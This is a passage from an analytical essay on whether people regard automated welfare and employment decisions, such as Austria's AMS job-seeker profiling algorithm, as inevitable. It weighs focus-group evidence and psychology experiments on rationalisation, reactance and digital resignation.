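None of the Norwegians quoted by Schmager and colleagues said that AI would come regardless of what citizens thought. Neither did the Finnish claimants or the Finns quoted by Rannisto and Vainionpää, although some of the latter saw digital processes as an ordinary part of life.

If one person in five believed that automation was inevitable and would say so in an interview, a random group of 20 would include at least one of them about 99 times out of 100. If only one person in 20 did, the group would include at least one about 64 times out of 100. On these assumptions, the view was probably not widespread among people like the Norwegian participants, since the article reports none of them expressing it. But the researchers did not ask about it directly, so some participants may well have held the belief without finding a reason to mention it. Articles of this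 kind also print only a fraction of what people say.

The British job seekers came closer to seeing automated decisions as inevitable. Most thought that automation was already common in recruitment. "I think this already happens. It's business as usual," said one about simple filters. They inferred this from very quick rejections and from identical emails sent by different employers. None could remember an employer telling them about it, so they regarded automation as normal without knowing whether it had been used on them.

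Focus group participants accepted the filters they believed were already in use and rejected full automation, which most of them thought did not yet exist. They may accept whatever they take to be established. But the systems they considered normal were also the least intrusive, so they may equally accept mild automation and reject the extreme kind. The focus groups cannot show which explanation is right, because that would require describing the same system to some people as already in use and to others as a proposal.

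The clearest statements of inevitability come from people who had fought a system. Saxinger interviewed seven of them between April and November 2022, while Austria's highest administrative court was considering a case about the AMS's profiling model. All seven expected the AMS to introduce the model in the end. Some expected this whatever the court decided, because they thought the AMS would bring the system back immediately if the judges found it lawful and would otherwise adjust it until it complied. Some also thought that a recession would lead to budget cuts, and that the AMS would then want the software to save on staff.

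Their experience with the AMS supported this view. One interviewee with inside knowledge said the idea of sorting job seekers into groups first came up in the late 1990s, faded away and returned about a decade before the interview. Another remembered being surprised by the news of the algorithm but also feeling "aha there again is something". People close to the unemployed saw it as one more in a long line of projects that did not meet job seekers' needs.

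So far, they have been wrong, since the project had ended by the time a court annulled the ban. Their mistake shows that well-informed opponents can overestimate how certain a system is to arrive. They had also campaigned against it, so believing that a system is inevitable does not always keep people from acting. By 2022, however, they were mostly waiting for the court, and one called the situation a "stalemate". They thought they had raised awareness and damaged the AMS's reputation, but none felt they had clearly won.

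They may have found it hard to imagine a victory because the algorithm was only part of what they objected to. When Saxinger asked who was responsible for it, the discussion moved from the software to the AMS, then to politics and the labour market. Many saw the system as a symptom of larger problems with unemployment in Austria, which stopping one program would not solve. Not all of them opposed automation. Some had expected a sophisticated AI and were disappointed by a simple formula, and many thought that a technology less dependent on human choices might have done the job better.

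The seven interviews cannot show how common this expectation was in Austria. Saxinger recruited people through organisations involved in the dispute and their contacts, and the interviewees were recalling events from up to four years earlier. Campaigners may also have a reason to warn that a system will return, since this keeps their supporters alert.

The AMS staff Zenkl interviewed also expected more AI, but they responded by imagining a version they would like. He calls this "taming", a term he takes from research on how people deal with an uncertain future. It usually began with a complaint about the existing software. One counsellor estimated that 80% of the work was looking at the computer and reports and only 20% talking to clients. Another described their role as a "living form field". Staff then imagined giving AI the tasks they disliked, such as documentation, searching through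 rules and suggesting suitable courses, while they kept the conversation and the final decision for themselves. Some imagined it as a librarian or a helper in the background.

The staff hoped that AI would free them from the software they already had. Zenkl distinguishes taming from resignation, because the staff expected something good to come of AI, and from resistance, because they did not call for action against it. They also did not question the employment policies that create much of the paperwork. In the terms used for citizens, this is acceptance combined with approval, but the staff approved of an assistant they had only imagined. A manager could correctly report that employees were open to AI and still meet strong opposition after buying a system that ranked clients or measured staff performance.

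The evidence that the interviewees thought AI inevitable is weaker than it first appears. "Inevitable" is Zenkl's word for how they described digital systems, and he doesn't say how many saw them this way. One of his sample questions was how new technologies would change their work in the next few years, which assumes that their work will change. Branch managers nominated the interviewees and may have chosen colleagues who were interested in technology.

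But these employees knew that a system can fail. Most of them brought up the controversy over the AMS algorithm themselves, although Zenkl deliberately avoided asking about it. Their own employer had tested this profiling system and never fully introduced it, yet they still talked about the next one in terms of what it would do for them.

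## Why do people come to see these systems as inevitable?

Someone who calls automated benefit decisions inevitable may believe that automated systems will spread through the public sector, that a particular agency will use one, or that objecting will change nothing. People can hold one of these beliefs without the others. An engineer may be sure that most agencies will automate within ten years but still expect the local employment office to drop its profiling plan because the supplier is late and the money has run out. A claimant may be certain that her agency will introduce a system but still complain in the hope of getting a better appeals procedure. A man who thinks AI is a passing fashion may see no point in writing to an agency that has never answered his letters.

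Each belief needs different evidence. Yearly counts of agencies that use software help show whether it will spread. To predict what a single agency will do, it is more useful to know whether it has signed a contract, whether the law allows the system, and how often announced systems go into use. To find out whether objections matter, researchers would have to compare plans that met opposition with similar plans that did not.

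When British job seekers called automated filters "business as usual", they were describing how widely the technology was already used. The seven Austrians who expected the AMS to bring back its profiling model were predicting what one agency would do, and they had still thought it worth objecting.

Whether objecting is pointless also depends on whether one person objects or many do. A person who doesn't sign a petition with 4,000 names because one more signature would make almost no difference is right about that, but the petition could still have an effect. Perceived inevitability in the full sense, the belief that a system will come whatever citizens think or do, is therefore more than a prediction that the system will come. It includes the belief that the system would come even if many people resisted.

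### Does technology follow a course of its own?

The oldest theory behind such beliefs is technological determinism, which holds that each invention leads to the next without anyone choosing the direction, and that society has to adapt. According to this theory, an invention that exists will be used and will change institutions in a particular way. If the theory is right, once software can forecast unemployment, employment offices will sort people by the forecast.

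Critics reply that people choose between possible designs, and their choices reflect values and interests. Vinge and Fjaestad (2025), in *Algorithmic Rule*, apply this criticism to public administration. They argue that a technical decision can look unpolitical because engineers make it, even though it limits what politicians can decide later. They say technological development does not sustain itself, and that democratic bodies can and should control it. They also think most AI scandals had little to do with technology and happened because institutions were unprepared or did not take responsibility. A trade union and a social democratic think tank published their book, so they are not neutral about who should be in charge, but this does not weaken their argument.

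Austria's public employment service, the AMS, made forecasts much like those of other countries but concentrated its help on a different group of job seekers. This supports critics of determinism, because it means the software cannot have determined the policy. The example is less useful against the narrower claim that employment offices were bound to adopt some kind of forecast. Critics can more easily show that a system could have been different than that an agency could have done without one.

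People seem to see some technologies as inevitable but not others. *Biomedicine as a Socio-cultural and Ethical Challenge*, by Schicktanz, Amelang and colleagues, reports on a European research project that held focus groups about organ transplantation and genetic testing. In the Austrian groups, people described transplantation as steady progress that society had hardly influenced. People who discussed genetic testing, which was newer, saw it as driven by interests and worried about what employers might do with the data. Perhaps a technology seems to have developed by itself once people have forgotten the disputes about it. The same might be true of government software, with people seeing automated tax returns as progress and job-seeker profiling as driven by particular interests. But transplantation and genetic testing differ in much more than age, and nobody appears to have made a similar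 comparison for welfare systems.

### The argument that there is no alternative

A government can also argue that it has to automate part of the work because the population is ageing, more people need support, fewer people of working age are available to staff the offices, and taxpayers will not pay for more officials.

Automation is inevitable only if agencies have no other way to keep up with applications. People on last-resort income support in Sweden and Finland apply again every month. Applying every three months instead would cut the number of applications by two-thirds without any new software. The drawback is that someone whose income changes between applications would receive too much or too little for longer. A government may reasonably reject this change for that reason, but it would still have had an alternative to automation.

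*Discourse Strategies of Implementing Algorithmic Decision Support Systems* (Braunsmann, Gall and Rahn, 2022) studies efforts to win public legitimacy for the algorithm used by the AMS, Austria's public employment service. It uses a form of discourse analysis that examines how public debate establishes what counts as knowledge, and it identifies three strategies. One linked the algorithm with help and efficiency, another relied on its "referential agility" (roughly, the ease with which it could stand for different things), and the third presented it as part of the organisation. The study also found that the AMS itself played an important supporting role in the debate, which contradicts the idea that it had simply acquired a neutral tool.

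None of these strategies involves claiming that the algorithm was inevitable. Calling a system helpful is an argument that it is good, and people can disagree. The third strategy may still have encouraged a sense of inevitability, because once a system seems to belong to an organisation, discussion tends to move from whether to use it to how. In its leaflet, for example, the labour ministry reassured readers about how the AMS would use the model. If this was meant to settle the matter, it failed, since public criticism continued for years. An analysis of public statements cannot show what the job seekers who heard them came to believe.

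### Hearing about a system late, and having no way out

People can also learn from experience that objecting is useless. A shop that annoys its customers loses some of them and may notice, but claimants stay with a benefits office because they need the money and can't get it elsewhere. They apply again each month whether they like the new software or hate it, so the agency's figures don't show who is unhappy. If nothing changes after a year, unhappy claimants have some reason to conclude that the agency is ignoring them.

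Timing also makes these systems seem inevitable. Saxinger cites AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that monitors automated systems, as observing that activists can usually react only when an agency is already testing or using a system. By then the system may already have infringed people's rights. The AMS had a working model when it announced its plans in October 2018. It tested the model in 2019 and wanted to use it everywhere by January 2021. Anyone who first heard of the system from a caseworker during the trial learned of it after the AMS had decided to build it, and could easily have seen it as a fixed part of how the office worked.

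The Austrian timetable also suggests that citizens do not always hear about these systems too late. More than two years passed between the announcement and the planned start of full use, long enough for researchers to analyse the formula, for campaigners to organise, and for the data protection authority to ban the system. Public ignorance is probably a more common obstacle than a short timetable. Most people do not know that public bodies use such systems, as the Swedish and British surveys found, so they never see a point at which someone could have decided differently.

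The focus groups on organ transplantation show how people may react when they find out about a policy they didn't know existed. Austrian law allows doctors to remove organs from anyone who dies in the country, unless that person objected beforehand. Many participants learned this only during the discussion, and a large number felt patronised and said they distrusted the regulation. According to Schicktanz and colleagues, though, participants generally thought the rule was a good way to get enough organs, and protested because nobody had informed them. The researchers conclude that a policy that depends on an uninformed public is fragile.

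Saxinger concludes from this and related research by the Viennese sociologist Ulrike Felt and colleagues that Austrians generally accept regulations they assume to be beneficial, but complain when the authorities decide without them. These people are not resigned in the strict sense, because they approve of the rule and object only to how the state made it. A survey that asked only whether the rule was acceptable would miss their complaint, and few of them would sign a petition against the rule. Some Austrians may have felt the same about job-seeker profiling, but that would be harder to show, since many people disliked the profiling itself.

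In 1978, Austrians narrowly voted against starting up a nuclear power station that had already been built at Zwentendorf. Saxinger notes that Austrian opposition to nuclear energy was partly a protest against decisions imposed from above. Being left out can evidently make people resist as well as withdraw, so it would be wrong to attribute the belief that automated systems are inevitable to a national habit of giving in.

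Not everyone wants to be included. Schicktanz and colleagues interviewed people in several countries and found that some thought public participation in its usual form was undesirable or counterproductive, while others thought it was unrealistic. Only those who thought it was unrealistic come close to believing that objections are useless. People who think experts should decide may also not take part, but for a different reason.

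### Digital resignation and surveillance realism

Digital resignation is one theory of why people put up with data collection they dislike. *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) uses the term for people who want to control what digital companies know about them but feel unable to. The term doesn't cover people who are indifferent to what companies know, or people who think their privacy settings work.

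Draper and Turow describe people who fail to protect their privacy as rationally resigned, rather than careless or secretly content. Someone who spends an evening reading privacy policies will probably accept them anyway, because refusing would mean giving up a service that friends, schools or employers expect them to use. Draper and Turow also hold companies partly responsible, arguing that routine corporate practices encourage the feeling of helplessness and that companies benefit from it.

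In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which showed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data on ordinary people's communications. People demonstrated in the United States and Germany, but the British public reacted much less, although its government was heavily involved. In *The Advent of Surveillance Realism*, Dencik and Cable (2017) examined whether this meant that the British public agreed with the surveillance.

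Between February and August 2015, researchers held ten focus groups with 52 people across the UK, including students, pensioners, high earners, and young Muslim men and women. They told participants beforehand only that the discussion would be about digital media, so that people who knew little about surveillance would not stay away. After the opening questions, they gave each group a summary of the leaks. They also interviewed people from 11 organisations that did not specialise in digital rights but campaigned on issues such as the environment, workers' rights and war.

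The researchers concluded that the lack of transparency, knowledge and control had produced "resignation, not consent". They called the wider condition "surveillance realism", after the cultural theorist Mark Fisher's "capitalist realism", the idea that people recognise the injustices of capitalism but find it impossible to imagine a coherent alternative. Under surveillance realism, people are uneasy about data collection, but it comes to seem so normal and justified that they find it hard to picture a society organised differently. *Public resigned to data collection and surveillance* (2017), wired-gov's news summary of the research project, describes a widespread sense among the British public that surveillance is inevitable.

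The two theories overlap but explain different beliefs. Digital resignation is mostly the belief that one's own objections will achieve nothing. A resigned person could describe a better arrangement in detail and still click "accept". Surveillance realism goes further because it concerns whether people can imagine an alternative.

The evidence for "widespread" resignation is limited because it comes from ten focus groups. Many opinions in the groups were unformed or contradictory, and few participants thought of data collection when asked about surveillance until the researchers steered them towards it. Some associated surveillance with security and order. A muted public reaction could therefore come from approval, ignorance or resignation, and probably came from all three.

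### Can theories about companies explain attitudes to the state?

Digital resignation is a theory about consumers and companies. *An organisational cultivation of digital resignation?* (Bagger, 2021) applies it to employees whose firms used Workplace, a social media platform for companies. The employer chooses such a platform, and an employee who dislikes it may have to change jobs to avoid it. A welfare claimant usually has even less choice. If people become resigned because they want control and cannot get it, the theory should apply more strongly to claimants than to online shoppers.

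Other parts of the theory fit less well. A benefits agency doesn't profit from a claimant's data the way an advertising company does, so it has less reason to make people feel helpless, although it may still save money when they give up on a claim. It also has legal duties that most companies lack. In Sweden, anyone may generally see the documents that a public authority holds, and officials must be able to explain their decisions. Allhutter and colleagues could reconstruct much of the Austrian model partly because the AMS had answered official inquiries about it. Where people have a right to an explanation and an appeal that works in practice, resignation is less rational than it is towards a company that can tell them to go elsewhere.

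Vinge and Fjaestad doubt that these rights survive automation. They argue that when an agency turns its rules into code, it may no longer be able to explain a decision, even though the law on openness has not changed. They also warn that governments hand important functions to private firms. The difference between state and company then shrinks, and a claimant may be no better informed than a customer. Whether resignation towards an agency is reasonable therefore depends on how its appeals and openness rules work in practice, which can vary between offices in the same country.

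Surveillance realism seems closer to welfare because Dencik and Cable examined surveillance by the state as well as by companies. But intelligence agencies secretly collect data on almost everyone, and people rarely learn of any consequence. A benefit decision concerns one person, who receives a letter and notices if the money doesn't arrive. Claimants therefore have something definite to contest, while most citizens are not involved at all. People who have never heard of fraud risk scoring can hardly feel the unease that surveillance realism requires, so indifference is a simpler explanation in their case.

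### When people cannot picture anything else

*The Limits of the Imaginary* (Markham, 2021) provides the most direct evidence that people can criticise a technology and still have no alternative in mind. Over three years, researchers, artists and activists held eight public experiments in five countries to make people think more critically about digital platforms. Once participants looked behind the surface of the platforms, they became critical of how they operated, but they did not imagine alternatives.

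Markham attributes the belief that these systems are inevitable to "discursive closure", a process in which existing arrangements come to seem natural, neutral and legitimate, so people never start discussing alternatives. If this is right, telling people about a system's faults will not be enough to change that belief. Markham recommends repeated sessions in which facilitators help participants overcome their resignation.

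The explanation may be overstated. It is hard to invent a replacement for a global platform in an afternoon, and participants who fail may still believe that one is possible. Most participants had also used the platforms they were discussing for years.

Alternatives should be easier to imagine in welfare, because people already know of offices where an official reads the file and decides. Many people remember this system, and in many places it still exists. The campaign against the Austrian algorithm could therefore ask the AMS to stop using it without proposing anything new. According to Saxinger, the campaigners toured Upper Austria with a slot machine that represented the algorithm. This was a good way to show that a score might be unfair, but it didn't show passers-by how an overworked office should divide its time and money instead. The old system will also become a less convincing alternative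 as agencies lose staff who know how to assess a claim by hand.

### Perhaps people are simply right

All these explanations assume that the belief in inevitability needs explaining, but many people may hold it because of the automation they already see. They file their taxes online, receive automatic replies to job applications and read about AI at work. Employment offices in several countries already profile job seekers. People can sensibly conclude from this that automated decisions will become more common, without a ministry or a software firm having misled them.

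This reply is strong for the belief that the technology will spread, but weaker for beliefs about particular agencies, since even the well-informed Austrian campaigners were wrong about the AMS. But one mistaken forecast does not show that people generally overestimate the chances that a planned system will go into use. To find that out, researchers could ask people how likely various planned systems are to go into use, then compare the answers with what happened. If people were about right, there would be little need to explain their belief by rhetoric. If they were just as certain about the plans that failed, theories like Markham's would gain support.

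Even an accurate forecast does not show that objecting is useless. In an invented example, agencies plan 100 systems. Ninety meet no organised opposition, and 81 of these go into use. The other ten meet opposition, and four of them go into use. A citizen who gives a new plan an 85% chance of going ahead is right, because 85 of the 100 did. But the citizen could be wrong to conclude that objecting has no effect, because the chance was 90% without opposition and 40% with it. Opposition might make less difference than this gap suggests, since campaigners may choose to fight plans that are already in trouble.

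The prediction that a system will be adopted may also come true partly because people believe it. If everyone expects the system and stays silent for that reason, it will face no opposition and will probably be adopted. To find out whether someone considers a system inevitable, an interviewer should therefore ask how likely it is to go into use, and how likely that would be if thousands of people objected. Someone who answers "85%" to both questions considers the system inevitable, while someone who answers "85%" and then "40%" thinks it is likely because most people don't object.

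## Does seeing a system as inevitable make people accept it?

People who are sure that the employment office will introduce profiling despite objections can still dislike the idea. They may become resigned to it, or they may come to like it more because it seems certain, which psychologists call rationalisation. An agency could not tell these two responses apart by counting complaints. But if a court stopped the profiling, a resigned person would be relieved, while a person who had rationalised it might wonder what was wrong with the system.

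Psychologists have tested rationalisation with elections, tuition fees and traffic rules, and found it mainly among people with something at stake. In some experiments, people who expected an unwelcome rule instead disliked it more.

### Liking what seems likely

Psychologists use the term "sour grapes" for thinking less of something good because it has become unlikely, after the fox in Aesop's fable that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. They use "sweet lemons" for thinking better of something bad because it has become likely.

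An ordinary survey can't show whether seeing an outcome as inevitable makes people accept it. In the 1980 American presidential election, people tended to expect their preferred candidate to win, with a correlation of about 0.5 between preference and expectation. They may have liked a candidate because he seemed to be winning, or expected him to win because they liked him. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, avoided this problem by changing people's expectations first and then asking what they wanted.

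In the week before the 2000 election between George W. Bush and Al Gore, the researchers approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read one of five forecasts, supposedly from experts who had predicted the last four elections almost exactly. The forecasts ranged from a Gore victory by 51% to 43%, through a tie, to a Bush victory by the same margin. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them, from 1 to 9.

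Republicans liked Bush more when he seemed likely to win and less when he seemed likely to lose. They also liked Gore more when the forecast favoured him. As Gore's chances fell, Democrats liked him less and Bush slightly more, although the change for Bush fell just short of statistical significance. The forecast made no clear difference to people who supported neither party.

An election forecast also tells people how popular a candidate is, and that popularity might itself influence them. The second study avoided this by using a decision that students could not vote on. At Stanford, 203 students read that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition over the next three years. The change was an increase or a decrease, and either very large or small. Students rated a very large increase as less undesirable when it seemed more likely, and a very large decrease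 as less desirable when it seemed less likely. For small changes, the likelihood did not affect the ratings.

Rationalisation made bad news more bearable, but students still preferred decreases to increases, and partisans still preferred their own candidate. The experiment may also have changed expectations less than its percentages suggest. When the researchers tested the wording on another 183 students, no group came close to thinking the change was certain. On average, students rated the likelihood at 4.3 out of 9 after reading "20%", 4.6 after "50%" and 6.0 after "80%".

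### When people push back

A restriction can also make people want the forbidden thing more. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel their freedom is under threat become motivated to restore it, a state he called "reactance". In an early experiment, people found a record much more desirable once they learned they could not choose it as a gift.

Reactance and rationalisation predict opposite responses to the same new rule. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) suggested in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* that the response depends on whether the rule is certain. They noticed that most research on rationalisation dealt with things that had already happened or definitely would, while people in reactance experiments could usually still get around the restriction, for example by buying the record they had been refused.

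Their first experiment involved 76 students, who read that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. One group learned nothing else. Another learned that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third learned that the law still needed a majority of officials to vote for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who thought the law was certain were more favourable to lower limits, and those who thought it could still fail were less favourable. Only students who often drove in the city showed these differences.

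The second experiment tested how 258 Americans reacted to a ban on using a phone while driving. The ban was described as certain, very likely or somewhat likely, in either the United States or India. Compared with people who read about no ban, those who read that the United States would certainly introduce one attached less importance to phoning at the wheel, while those who read that it might still fail there attached more. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India. This ruled out the simpler explanation that people take a certain law to be sensible because nobody seems to oppose it, which should have changed their opinion of phoning at the wheel wherever the law applied.

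People who thought the ban was very likely pushed back about as much as people who thought it was somewhat likely. This seems to contradict the tuition experiment, where an 80% chance of an increase was enough for students to start accepting it. But the students read about an estimate by trustees, with no vote to come, and higher fees don't forbid anything. The American drivers were about to lose something they could still do, and could imagine officials voting against the ban.

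Later work by Brehm and others offers one explanation for why certainty matters. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, describe his theory that people make an effort when a goal is important to them and difficult but possible. Resistance should therefore be weakest when people can easily restore their freedom or cannot restore it at all. Schumpe and Leander prefer a theory that treats a forbidden act as one of several means to a goal, and they argue that offering people another means reduces resistance. If they are right, a claimant who can still ask for an official might have less reason to resist the software.

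If the results of these experiments apply to welfare software, then compared with claimants who have heard nothing about a system's prospects, those who hear that a ministry is considering it should dislike it more, and those who hear that nothing can stop it should dislike it less. Neither message should change the opinions of people who will never claim benefits.

It is unclear whether claimants would see the software as a loss of freedom. A wrongly rejected claimant loses money, and a score that claimants are never told about does not restrict them in any way they can notice. Losing the chance to explain one's case to an official is closer to a loss of freedom. Laurin and colleagues also expect some restrictions to be too sudden or too repugnant for people to rationalise, even when those restrictions are certain. The Austrian campaigners, who expected the AMS algorithm to come and went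 on condemning it, may be an example, although most of them were not job seekers.

### After the rule takes effect

Inevitability concerns the future, but many people first hear of a system when it is already running. Kristin Laurin, who led the 2012 experiments, later studied whether opinions shift on the day a change takes effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes her three field studies, published in 2018.

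The first study was about a ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco. Residents surveyed just after the ban began were more positive about it than those surveyed just before. The study was small and preliminary, with 29 people before the ban and 50 after, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*.

In the second study, 248 smokers in Ontario reported how much of their smoking they did in various places, including some that a new law was about to make smoke-free. Laurin asked them again either two days before the law took effect or two days after. Those asked before gave much the same figures as the first time. Those asked after recalled having smoked less in the newly smoke-free places than they had originally reported, which made the law seem less of a sacrifice.

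In the third study, 621 Americans gave their opinion of Donald Trump in December 2016, shortly before his inauguration in January, and in the three days after it. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many opinions had become more positive as had become more negative. Opinions also improved among people who had disliked his performance at the ceremony and among those who had learned nothing new about him. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing*, Laurin attributes this to "psychological realness", the sense that something is now part of one's life. The inauguration had been practically certain for weeks, so certainty alone can't explain a change within days.

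A much larger project has since compared people's resistance to policies before and after they take effect. *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) combined survey data from 49,674 people with six preregistered experiments involving another 4,629. The surveys covered workplace smoking bans in Europe, seat belt laws in the United States and speed limits in the Netherlands. People resisted planned policies more than existing ones.

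*Unpopular policies get an easier ride once passed* (Reynolds, 2025) describes some of the experiments. In one, 719 people imagined a 30% tax increase on cars, alcohol or meat, which the government either would introduce or had already introduced. They were angrier about the tax that was still to come. In another, 600 people imagined a ban on commuting by car. Those who thought it was still to come felt they would lose more and focused less on what society would gain. Emphasising the benefits of the ban to another 622 people beforehand reduced their anger.

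These experiments support the idea that resistance fades, but Granulo and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require self-deception. They believe that people focus on a change while it is happening, and so on what they will lose, then judge the new situation more impartially once the change is over. The experiments can't show what the belief in inevitability does before a policy starts, because they compared "planned" with "already in place", and someone may regard a planned tax as either certain or avoidable.

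One of the researchers, Armin Granulo, concludes in TUM's *Why people reject new rules* (2025) that resistance is "less robust than many politicians fear". However, the comparison between smoking bans and automated benefit decisions has limits. Everyone in an office notices the cleaner air after a ban, and smokers get used to going outside, but few people notice the savings when an agency automates its decisions, and someone who has wrongly lost a payment is unlikely to focus on them. Participants who imagined a tax that had been in place for a year also hadn't spent that year paying it.

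People can also favour an existing arrangement simply because it exists. *Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA* (Hamrak and Simonovits, 2026) surveyed 5,053 Americans and compared their opinions of real drugs and invented drugs with the same properties. Support for legality was about 39 points higher for the typical legal drug than for its invented equivalent, and about 13 points lower for the typical illegal one. Information about harm reduced the advantage of the legal drugs by about 18 points. Welfare software may not have the same advantage. Americans know that alcohol is legal, but most people in Sweden and Britain did not know that public bodies used automated decisions, so even a system that has run for years is new to them.

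The nearest example to a benefits check in this research is the vaccine pass that governments considered during the Covid-19 pandemic. *COVID-19 Vaccine Passport and International Traveling* reports an experiment in which some Americans read a "status quo" version of a text about such a pass. They considered the pass more important than a control group did and were less likely to agree with four of the five statements calling it unfair. Both the pass and an automated eligibility check use a person's record to determine what they can have. But most people could get a pass by being vaccinated, whereas claimants can't change their employment history.

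Restrictions can also have effects beyond opinion. *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021) found that resistance to compulsory Covid-19 vaccination lowered people's intention to get a flu vaccine and to follow other protective measures. A claimant who resents a compulsory system might likewise be less open with the agency about other matters, but none of these studies tested that.

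### How far to trust the experiments

The 2012 experiments were very small. The speed limit study had about 25 students in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of around 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is a very large effect for a few sentences about a law. The phone ban study was little better, with about 32 people in each of its eight groups. Small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only the exaggerated ones reach statistical significance. The drop in support among students who thought the speed limit could still fail was not quite significant, except among frequent drivers.

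No one seems to have directly replicated the 2002 or 2012 experiments. Kay and colleagues mention that William and Claire McGuire failed to find rationalisation in 1991, perhaps because they asked students about matters such as the price of sports tickets. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the fact.

Cognitive dissonance theory is one of the main sources of the idea that people accept what they see as inevitable. It holds that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs and actions conflict, and adjust one to fit the other. In a classic type of experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion and then move towards the essay's position, especially if they chose to write it. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories and did not confirm the main prediction. Students who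 could choose whether to defend higher tuition fees were no more likely to change their minds than students who had to, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports.

This doesn't refute the research on elections and speed limits, because nobody chose those outcomes and the effect there doesn't depend on choice. But it is a reason to be careful with small experiments from the same tradition. The finding that people resist a policy less once it exists has by far the best support. The claim that certainty by itself makes people like a future policy more rests on a few hundred participants.

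### Expecting AI without wanting it

Opinion on AI is much less favourable than it would be if people approved of whatever they expected. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things that AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of these, chosen at random, on whether they would happen, how risky and how useful they were, and whether they were positive or negative overall. Each item received about 230 ratings. The researchers converted the averages to a scale from −100 (least likely or most negative) to 100 (most likely or most positive), with zero as neutral.

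The statement that AI "supervises our private life" scored +55.6 for likelihood and −50.6 for value. Misuse of AI by criminals scored +67.7 and −66.1. The average across all 71 statements was +12.7 for likelihood and −19.7 for value, so Germans on the whole expected AI to do more of these things than they wanted.

Across the statements, the correlation between how likely people thought an outcome was and how much they liked it was 0.054. Likelihood therefore accounts for about 0.3% of the differences in how much people liked the outcomes, while perceived risk and benefit together account for about 96%. Even if most people expect AI surveillance, a ministry can't infer that they have accepted it, except in the sense that they haven't stopped it.

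This result does not disprove rationalisation, however. Rationalisation means that people see the same outcome as a little better once it seems certain, while the correlation compares 71 different outcomes, from medical diagnosis to crime. If believing an outcome was inevitable added five points to its rating, AI surveillance would rise from −50.6 to −45.6 and remain one of the least popular outcomes. The correlation would hardly change, because the ratings for crime and medicine differ by far more than five points.

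Comparing people with each other is slightly more informative. Those who generally expected more from AI thought it riskier (a correlation of 0.21) and somewhat more useful (0.14), but they were no more positive overall. Rationalisation should have made them more positive, unless the extra risk they saw cancelled it out. But people who expect a lot from AI may differ from others in many ways, and short statements about the next decade are a poor test of how people react when they hear that their own benefits office has signed a contract.

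None of the welfare and employment experiments described so far compared people who were told that the system was certain to be introduced with people who were told that it was still under discussion, so they do not show whether seeing a system as inevitable makes people accept it. The German experiment varied who decides, the British one varied accuracy, cost and appeals, and Dong and colleagues varied speed and false rejections.

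The wording of Dong and colleagues' question may still have affected the answers. They asked whether people would prefer a public servant or the program, which implies that the choice is open. If the 2012 experiments are right, affected people push back in this situation and others don't. Some of the nearly six-point gap between claimants and non-claimants could then be reactance, and the gap would shrink or even reverse if the government announced that the decision was final. The gap may equally come from bad experiences with the agency, in which case an announcement would not change it.

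### Other reasons for not objecting

Ignorance explains much of the public silence about these systems, but it does not explain favourable survey answers, because respondents have just read a description of the system. Rationalisation cannot explain those answers either, unless the description made the system sound inevitable, because respondents learned about it only a minute earlier. Researchers could easily test how much of the silence is due to ignorance by informing people and seeing how many then object.

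People with nothing at stake have little reason to oppose a system or to rationalise it. In both sets of experiments, they kept their opinions whatever they heard about the outcome. Most respondents in surveys on welfare software have little at stake, so their support is probably not rationalisation. They may like the idea, trust the agency or not care. But stakes can't explain most of the variation in opinion, since the views of claimants and non-claimants differed only slightly.

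Trust in the agency is a more likely reason for acceptance than a belief in inevitability, at least among the Norwegians interviewed about sick leave, although the German surveys have conflicting results on whether people who trust the agency are more supportive. Trust can also look like a belief in inevitability, because people who trust the agency and people who have given up on it both leave the decision to others. After a scandal, trusting people could lose that trust, while resigned people would see their view of the agency confirmed.

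People's views of claimants might matter most for fraud risk scoring. Someone who thinks that many claimants cheat, or that they are to blame for being out of work, may consider extra checks fair and wrongly suspended payments a minor harm. Their approval would have nothing to do with whether the system is accurate or inevitable. Pew's question about using AI to find benefit fraud can't show how common this view is, because it did not measure what people thought of claimants, and someone who thinks nearly all claimants are honest can still want the agency to catch the rest.

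Dong and colleagues' third study provides some indirect evidence against a strong version of this explanation. Non-claimants penalised large increases in false rejections slightly more than claimants did, whereas they should have tolerated them more easily if they cared little about claimants. However, the study was about applications, and it described the people rejected as entitled to the benefit. Suspicion of claimants would matter most for fraud scores, which concern people whose entitlement is in doubt.

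Dong and colleagues warn that people who need a benefit may not apply because they fear being falsely accused of fraud, particularly when an agency's software has a name like "FraudCaster". Those who stay away don't appear in the agency's figures or complain, so the agency could easily mistake their fear for acceptance.

### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could test how believing a system is inevitable affects acceptance by describing the same benefits software to claimants and non-claimants. They would tell a random third of each group that the decision to use it is final, another third that the decision is still open, and the rest nothing about its status. They would then ask separately whether people think the system is good and fair, and whether they would act to oppose it.

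The last question should involve a real action if possible, such as writing a comment that the researchers pass on to the ministry. Ticking a box marked "I would object" takes no effort, but a few minutes of unpaid writing will put off people who think it is useless. The main explanations predict different results.

| Why people accept the system | Approval when it is final instead of open | Objections when it is final instead of open |
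|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | Higher, mostly among claimants | Fewer |
| Resignation | The same | Fewer |
| They think the system is good | The same | Few in both cases |
| They are indifferent | The same, near the middle of the scale | Few in both cases |

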